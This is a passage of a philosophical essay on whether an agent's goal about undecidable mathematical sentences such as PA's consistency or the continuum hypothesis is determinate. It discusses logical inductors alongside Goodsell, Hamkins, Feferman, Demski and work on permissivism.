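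Goodsell (2021), in *Arithmetic is Determinate*, separates the question of whether our arithmetical sentences have a determinate meaning from the question of whether the numbers themselves have a determinate arrangement, however we talk about them. This debate tends to conflate the two. Goodsell argues that the numbers do have a determinate arrangement, starting from the principle that it can't be indeterminate what a collection's members are. For example, even if it is unclear who belonged to a band in 1955, it can't be unclear whether a given musician is one of five particular people.

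So if each of some things determinately fails to encode a contradiction in PA, it is determinate that none of them encodes one. A sceptic can still claim that it is indeterminate which things are all the natural numbers. Goodsell's main theorem rules this out too, provided the numbers are determinately distinct and the second-order Peano axioms are determinately true. These axioms include induction for every collection of numbers, whether or not a formula can define it. Under these assumptions, the theorem shows that every arithmetical sentence is determinately true or determinately false.

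Someone troubled by Field's puzzle probably won't grant that second-order induction is determinately true, because that principle is strong enough to exclude non-standard numbers. Goodsell also accepts that the result concerns numbers rather than words, so it doesn't establish what an agent's symbols refer to.

A better reason to side with the realist here is that a proof is a finite list of sentences, so if "finite" had no determinate meaning, neither would "proof", "theorem" or "undecidable in PA". A sceptic about whether PA is consistent would then also have to be a sceptic about which sentences are undecidable, and could not accept the description of the two agents' situation that raised the problem.

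### Pluralism about sets

This argument does not carry over to the continuum hypothesis, because we can define proofs without mentioning sets of real numbers. *The set-theoretic multiverse* (Hamkins, 2011) argues that there are many concepts of set, each with its own universe of sets, and that the hypothesis is true in some universes and false in others. Hamkins contrasts this with the universe view, on which there is a single universe, in which the hypothesis is either true or false.

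Hamkins's evidence comes mainly from forcing, the method Cohen used for his result on the continuum hypothesis. Forcing starts from one universe of sets and describes a larger one, in which the hypothesis may have a different truth value. A defender of the universe view must treat the larger universe as a useful fiction. Hamkins compares this to how mathematicians once treated the square root of −1, which isn't a real number but exists in the larger, now accepted system of complex numbers.

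He also argues that no new axiom could settle the hypothesis in the way people once hoped. In *Is the dream solution to the continuum hypothesis attainable?* (2012), he calls the hypothesis a switch that set theorists have flicked many times between true and false. He argues that they have so much experience working with both cases that they would reject an axiom implying that one of them is illusory.

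If Hamkins is right, "gain 10 if the continuum hypothesis is true" is an incomplete goal, like "arrive at noon" without a time zone. One way to complete it is to name a universe. ZFC proves that the hypothesis holds in the constructible universe, where Gödel's axiom of constructibility is true. If the goal concerns that universe, the price goes to 1 under every inductor over ZFC, and both agents eventually act. ZFC also proves that the hypothesis fails in some of the extensions that forcing describes. If the goal concerns one of those, both agents eventually abstain.

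The agent could instead care about all the universes and give each a weight. Hamkins notes that we may prefer some universes to others. If the agent gives weight w to the universes where the hypothesis is true, acting is worth 10w − 5(1 − w), which is the original formula with w in place of the price. The 0.2 agent and the 0.8 agent then weight the universes differently, so they have different goals and neither is mistaken. This reading is derived from Hamkins's view, but he doesn't propose it, and his view doesn't supply the weights.

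Defenders of the universe view reply that the independence of the continuum hypothesis shows only that our axioms are weak. On their view the two agents share a goal, as they do with "PA is consistent". They point to large cardinal axioms, which assert that extremely large infinite sets exist and have settled many questions about simpler sets of real numbers in a consistent way. But these axioms have not settled the continuum hypothesis. Feferman (1997) notes in *Is CH a definite mathematical problem?* that a theorem by Levy and Solovay apparently blocks a great many proposed solutions.

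A formal theory of the multiverse makes the hypothesis look even less definite. *Internal Categoricity and the Generic Multiverse* (2025) describes two ways of reading such a theory. If we treat the worlds as genuine alternatives, the hypothesis is true in some and false in others, so the agent's goal has to specify which worlds it refers to. If we look instead for a single universe behind all the worlds, the language for describing that universe can't express the hypothesis, so nobody can state the goal.

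Feferman has a different reason for denying that the hypothesis is a definite problem. It would be definite if the collection of all sets of sets of natural numbers existed independently of us, but he finds that metaphysical claim completely implausible. He is more willing to regard set theory as a story. Many things are true or false in *Hamlet*, but the play leaves other questions about its characters open. He says mathematical stories seem less arbitrary than works of fiction because their objects have very few characteristics, which leaves fewer options about what to tell.

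Feferman later proposed a logical test for definiteness, which Rathjen develops in *The scope of Feferman's semi-intuitionistic set theories and his second conjecture* (2019). Under this test, a statement φ is definite if it satisfies the law of excluded middle, "φ or not-φ". For indefinite statements, Feferman would replace classical logic with intuitionistic logic, which does not assume this law.

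This change could alter the agent's decision. Suppose the agent gives the hypothesis a probability of 0.3, its negation 0.4, and "neither" the remaining 0.3. The utility function assigns no value to "neither". If we count it as 0, acting is worth 3 − 2 = 1, and the agent acts. If we follow the original rule and use 1 − 0.3 as the probability that the hypothesis is false, acting is worth 3 − 3.5 = −0.5, and the agent abstains.

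A logical inductor can't have limiting prices of this kind, because its limiting prices for φ and not-φ add up to 1. An agent that uses a logical inductor has therefore accepted classical logic for the hypothesis. Someone who shares Feferman's doubts needs either to use a different kind of inductor or to accept Field's position, on which an indeterminate sentence is still true or false, but is neither determinately true nor determinately false.

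### Making the inductor part of the agent

So far we have assumed that a goal assigns utilities to ways the world could be, and that prices come in afterwards. Abram Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* rejects this order. Demski uses a theory by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker that assigns both probabilities and utilities to events, which are anything the agent can think about, such as "I act" or "I act and φ is true". The theory doesn't require complete worlds, since the agent may be able to describe any event in more detail.

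The utilities must fit together. If A and B are exclusive events, then

U(A or B) = [P(A) × U(A) + P(B) × U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

In the running decision, "I act and φ is true" has a utility of 10, and "I act and φ is false" has a utility of −5. If acting doesn't affect φ's probability, the formula gives "I act" a utility of −2 for the 0.2 agent and 7 for the 0.8 agent. Jeffrey and Bolker don't treat the values 10 and −5 as more basic than −2 and 7. Each is an agent's own evaluation, so the two agents agree about the utilities of some events and disagree about others.

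Demski proposes to do the same with a logical inductor. The agent needs only an expected utility that it revises each day without becoming exploitable. The inductor that makes the revisions is then part of the agent, and we can't describe the agent's preferences without it. On this view, the 0.2 agent and the 0.8 agent have different preferences, and there is no further question about whose price is correct.

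Demski's argument partly concerns goals that no program can compute. Suppose an agent gets 10 if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. A program that reads the agent's history day by day can output 10 once the button is pressed, but it can never safely output −10, because the agent might still press the button later. The agent can still form and revise a probability that it will press the button, so it can evaluate its options without computing the utility of a whole history.

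Whether this applies to the running decision depends on what we count as a world. If a world is a completion of the theory, a program can compute the utility by looking up whether φ is true in that world. If a world is a record of finite facts, such as whether a contradiction in PA appears among proofs of each length, "PA is consistent" works like the button. A program could output −5 after finding a contradiction, but it could never safely output 10.

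A reviewer of the essay finds the argument insufficient because the theory of Jeffrey and Bolker offers at most a hint of a solution until someone explains what language the events come from and how the agent updates its evaluations. The reviewer also doubts that we need goals no program can compute, and gives an example in which events don't help. Someone picks a program at random, and the button gets pressed on day n if the program halts after n steps. We can compute the probability of every finite stretch of this history. But the probability that the button ever gets pressed is Chaitin's constant, the probability that a random program halts, which no program can compute.

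A logical inductor would still produce an estimate of this number every day. But a consistent theory can settle only finitely many of the number's digits, so nothing guarantees that the estimates approach the true value, which supports the reviewer's doubt. Demski later acknowledged that the essay had set up a false dichotomy for illustration, and that defining utility on events and allowing uncomputable goals are separate points.

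The subjectivist position also has trouble with an agent's changes of mind. Suppose an inductor's price for φ is 0.5 on day 10 and 0.2 on day 1,000. If the price is part of the goal, the agent's goal changes between those days, and on day 10 the agent has a reason to prevent the change. But a logical inductor defers to its own later prices. The subjectivist can avoid this conflict by counting the whole inductor as part of the goal, rather than any one day's price, so that the agent wants whatever the inductor eventually recommends.

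A case Demski describes suggests that the subjectivist's description is not always complete. When delay has some benefit, an agent with a logical inductor could put off pressing the button forever while always expecting to press it later. Its beliefs would be coherent, just as a belief in non-standard numbers is. Demski notes that if we had built such a system, we might have strong objections. But we could hardly say that the agent failed to get what it wanted unless its goal depended on whether it actually pressed the button, as well as on its own expectations. The same applies to a goal about "PA is consistent", where there is a fact outside the agent. It doesn't apply to *b*, and for that goal the subjectivist's description seems complete.

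### Goals beyond the reach of evidence

A verificationist holds that a claim has content only if some possible evidence would count for or against it. By this standard, an agent can't really want φ to be true if nothing could ever show whether it is. The best argument for this view is that nothing the agent or anyone else will ever experience depends on whether the utility of its action is +10 or −5, so the two outcomes seem to differ in name only.

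This is convincing for *b* but less so for "PA is consistent". If PA is inconsistent, a finite search will find the contradiction. The agent would then know that its action had a utility of −5, so someone could observe the difference between the two outcomes. The verificationist could require possible evidence both for and against a sentence, but that would also make "this machine will run forever" meaningless, since no observation could establish that the machine never stops.

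A verificationist must also decide what counts as evidence. "PA is consistent" cannot be verified if only proofs in PA count, but it can be if proofs in ZFC count too. The content of the agent's goal would then depend on which theory we accept, even though the goal would refer to the same strings of symbols.

Intuitionists hold a related but weaker view. According to *Feferman on inherent vagueness of CH*, an intuitionist grants that every well-formed mathematical sentence has a definite sense, but won't attribute a truth value to it without a proof or refutation. On this view the two agents share a goal, because they understand the same sentence in the same way. But without a proof or refutation, an intuitionist can't say that either agent has achieved it.

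The same post raises a problem for anyone who thinks that the continuum hypothesis is too vague to have a truth value now but might get one from a new axiom. If the axiom made a vague sentence definite, it would change what the sentence meant, so we would be deluding ourselves if we claimed to have settled the original hypothesis. A new axiom would therefore give the two agents a new goal that they could agree on, without resolving their original disagreement.

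### Is this ordinary disagreement about priors?

Agents with different starting probabilities often choose differently, and we don't usually conclude that their goals are ill defined. But philosophers disagree about whether the same evidence can permit more than one rational degree of belief. Those who think it can are called permissivists.

In his 2005 arbitrariness objection to permissivism, Roger White imagines that my evidence permits me either to believe a claim or to disbelieve it. If I examine the evidence and come to believe the claim, I seem no more likely to be right than if I had taken a pill that gave me one of the two beliefs at random. A logical inductor's price could be chosen almost literally this way, since the builder could have tossed a coin to decide whether to aim it at 0.2 or 0.8, and the agent could know this.

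Permissivists such as Miriam Schoenfield reply that people assess evidence by different standards, and that each person can reasonably expect her own standards to lead to the truth. We can check that this holds for the two agents. Measure the error of a price q by its squared distance from the truth, which is (1 − q)² if φ is true and q² if φ is false. An agent whose own price is p expects the error of q to be

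p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

The 0.2 agent and the 0.8 agent therefore each expect an error of 0.16 from their own price and 0.52 from the other's, so each has a reason to keep its price. Because these reasons are symmetrical, they don't help a builder choose between the two inductors. Neither White's objection nor the reply applies to *b*, because there is no truth about *b* that a standard could lead to or miss.

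In ordinary cases, further evidence can bring people's probabilities closer together. Suppose two people agree that a coin lands heads either 80 or 20 per cent of the time, but one gives the 80 per cent claim a probability of 0.2 and the other gives it 0.8. Each head multiplies their odds on that claim by 4, and each tail divides them by 4. After five more heads than tails, their probabilities are about 0.996 and 0.9998. For an undecidable sentence, the theorems don't change the odds.

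Learning something that the theory doesn't prove may even drive agents apart. Consider two inductors over ZFC that price the continuum hypothesis at 0.2 and 0.8, and suppose both agents come to accept that ZFC is consistent. As we saw, the builder can choose the limiting prices of all four combinations, for example:

| Combination | 0.2 inductor | 0.8 inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis true, ZFC consistent | 0.06 | 0.72 |
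| Hypothesis true, ZFC inconsistent | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Hypothesis false, ZFC consistent | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| Hypothesis false, ZFC inconsistent | 0.08 | 0.14 |

Conditioning both inductors on the consistency of ZFC increases the two agents' disagreement about the hypothesis. The first inductor's price for it falls to 0.06/0.78, or about 0.08, and the second's rises to about 0.92.

Neither feature is unique to mathematics. Two people can draw opposite conclusions from the same news if they disagree about what it indicates. And we can't collect evidence on some empirical questions, such as whether the number of ammonites that ever lived was even. People with different priors on that question will never converge, but hardly anyone doubts that it has an answer.

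Clarke-Doane, in *What is Absolute Undecidability?*, explains why lasting disagreement might matter more in mathematics than in empirical matters. He considers agents who know all the logical consequences of their beliefs, understand the relevant concepts and make no mistakes of attention or imagination. If such agents could still disagree about a mathematical claim, this suggests that our concepts don't fix its truth value. Something else can fix the truth value of an empirical claim. Our word "ammonite" refers to particular animals partly because we have been in causal contact with their remains. We have no causal contact with sets, so if our concepts don't fix the truth value of the continuum hypothesis, it seems that nothing else could.

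Clarke-Doane then argues that this test would count far too much as indeterminate to single out the continuum hypothesis. Able and well-informed mathematicians have rejected the axiom of choice, and Edward Nelson rejected the principle of induction in arithmetic. They don't seem to have made a logical error or misunderstood the concepts. If their disagreement with other mathematicians would survive perfect reasoning, then the test counts typical axioms as indeterminate too.

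The two agents' disagreement is even weaker evidence of indeterminacy than these mathematicians' disagreement. Nelson had arguments for his view, whereas the agents differ only because their inductors were built differently. A builder can produce the same disagreement about any undecidable sentence, including "PA is consistent", so logical inductors' disagreement about the continuum hypothesis gives no reason to think the hypothesis lacks a truth value.
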